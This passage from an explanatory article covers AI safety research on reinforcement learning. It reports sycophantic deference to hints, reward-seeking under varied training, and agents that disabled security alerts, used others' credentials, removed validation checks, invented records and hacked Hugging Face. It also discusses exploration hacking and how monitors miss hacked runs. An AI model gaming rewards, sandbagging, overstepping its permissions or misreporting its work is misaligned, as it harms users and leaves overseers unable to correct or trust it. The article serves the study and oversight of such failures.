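Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Prompts included a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training, then measured whether a wrong hint changed the model's answer. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Wrong hints hardly affected models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or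 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options.

Training did not directly reward deference, but copying the hint was an easy way for the model to get answers right. A model that copies hints that are right 90% of the time scores 90% on its training questions, so it could look good at arithmetic if judged by reward alone. In every condition, the equation's estimate of the total change in deference differed from the measured change by less than 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model follows every hint.

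The equation also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed changes at each step. Internal measurements like these could help if a model's written answers concealed its reasoning. But training may also change how the model represents a feature internally, which complicates the measurements. The researchers avoided this by freezing the layers they measured, an approach they consider impractical for ordinary training.

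The Price equation requires the model's probabilities before and after an update, so it helps explain a change that has already happened but doesn't forecast the effects of later updates. It also applies only to traits that someone has thought to measure. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training, not only at the end, and subtracting a penalty from the reward if one starts to spread.

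Traits learned in one task can also carry over to others. Reflection trained Beam on customer-service conversations in which the simulated user held back information and the model had to ask for it. Beam then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. In the customer-service record alone, Beam would have appeared to behave as intended. Reflection noticed the problem by looking at the other tasks, and corrected it by penalising unnecessary questions there.

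### Varied training and reward-seeking

A model can earn reward in many different tasks by reasoning explicitly about what its grader wants. *Physics of RL*, an essay on the mathematics of such strategies, examines when training should be expected to favour this *reward-seeking* over habits that earn reward in one task without reasoning about grading.

In the essay's toy model, every answer either contains reward-seeking reasoning or does not. The AI has a separate skill level for each approach in each training environment, and that skill grows faster the more often it uses the approach. What it learns in one environment can also transfer to others. With a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it earns more reward from the start, or if the AI's skill at it improves fast enough to overtake the other approach.

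Adding environments helps the strategy that transfers better. In the selection example, one environment raised the log-odds of the shortcut by 0.005 per update. If ten environments each raised the log-odds of reward-seeking by the same amount, and every increase transferred fully to the others, its log-odds would rise by 0.05 per update, and it would draw level after about 276 updates instead of 2,760. A habit that worked in only one of the ten would not get this benefit. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore win from a much lower starting probability if training is varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing is close to a straight line when starting probability and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

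The essay calls this a hypothesis and lists assumptions that are probably unrealistic. One is that ordinary improvement at the task does nothing to improve reward-seeking answers. A reader's comment adds that reward-seeking may itself take training to learn and may depend on ordinary skill, in which case improving that skill directly could take less. Another comment notes that arithmetic also generalises across many tasks without being reward-seeking, so wide usefulness alone does not show that a strategy is reward-seeking.

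Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and others, 2026) develops these ideas into a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

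If that is right, the kind of varied training that helped the CoinRun agent learn to pursue the coin could strengthen a language model's motive to please its grader.

### Actions that nobody requested

A hack inside a sealed training task affects only the score. Agents with access to real tools can also change things outside their task, so monitoring them has to cover more than the quality of the final answer.

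OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case from the company's internal use of its agents. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent, apparently trying to comply, took this to include notifications from a monitoring system and disabled security alerts, which nobody had asked it to do. A check on whether the agent completed its task or sent any messages could have missed the problem.

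OpenAI also uses other AI agents to search for such failures by altering tasks and environments and watching what a model does. These searches found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, and invented replacement records without telling the user. The company does this because some failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use, or too serious to wait for.

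In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. TechRadar links the incident to agents exploiting flaws in the environments used to evaluate them.

### What published records can show

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI counts signs of misalignment across training steps and uses the counts when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. It acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to observe, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Findings from use by its own researchers may not apply to other users.

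Discarding flagged runs makes the remaining record harder to interpret. Suppose half of all training runs develop a serious hack, and monitors catch 90% of those. If a company discards every flagged run and releases models from the rest, about 9% of the released models still have the hack. If the monitors catch only half of the hacked runs, the share is about 33%. In both cases the company can truthfully report that no released model raised a flag during training. Readers also need to know how many runs it discarded and how often its monitors miss deliberately planted hacks.

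Clean behaviour during training may also fail to show what a model can do. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that when researchers made a model under-explore, it could keep reinforcement learning from bringing out an ability it had.

Readers can't compare companies by counting the hacks they publish, because a company that describes four may have looked harder than one that describes none, or may have been more willing to report them. Published cases show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes how the company fixed it, but not how often it happens, because each company chooses which cases to describe and rarely publishes the runs behind them.

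Test results are an imperfect substitute for the missing data. OpenAI found that models that often reason about whether they are being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect if they behaved best when observed. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were a useful guide to which model was safer but a less reliable guide to how often each would misbehave.

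Outside evaluators could reduce dependence on what companies choose to publish. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of an agreement OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months, with access to selected training checkpoints, data, flagged behaviours and records of changes made during training. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.

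OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, including evidence for the reports' conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects those conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.
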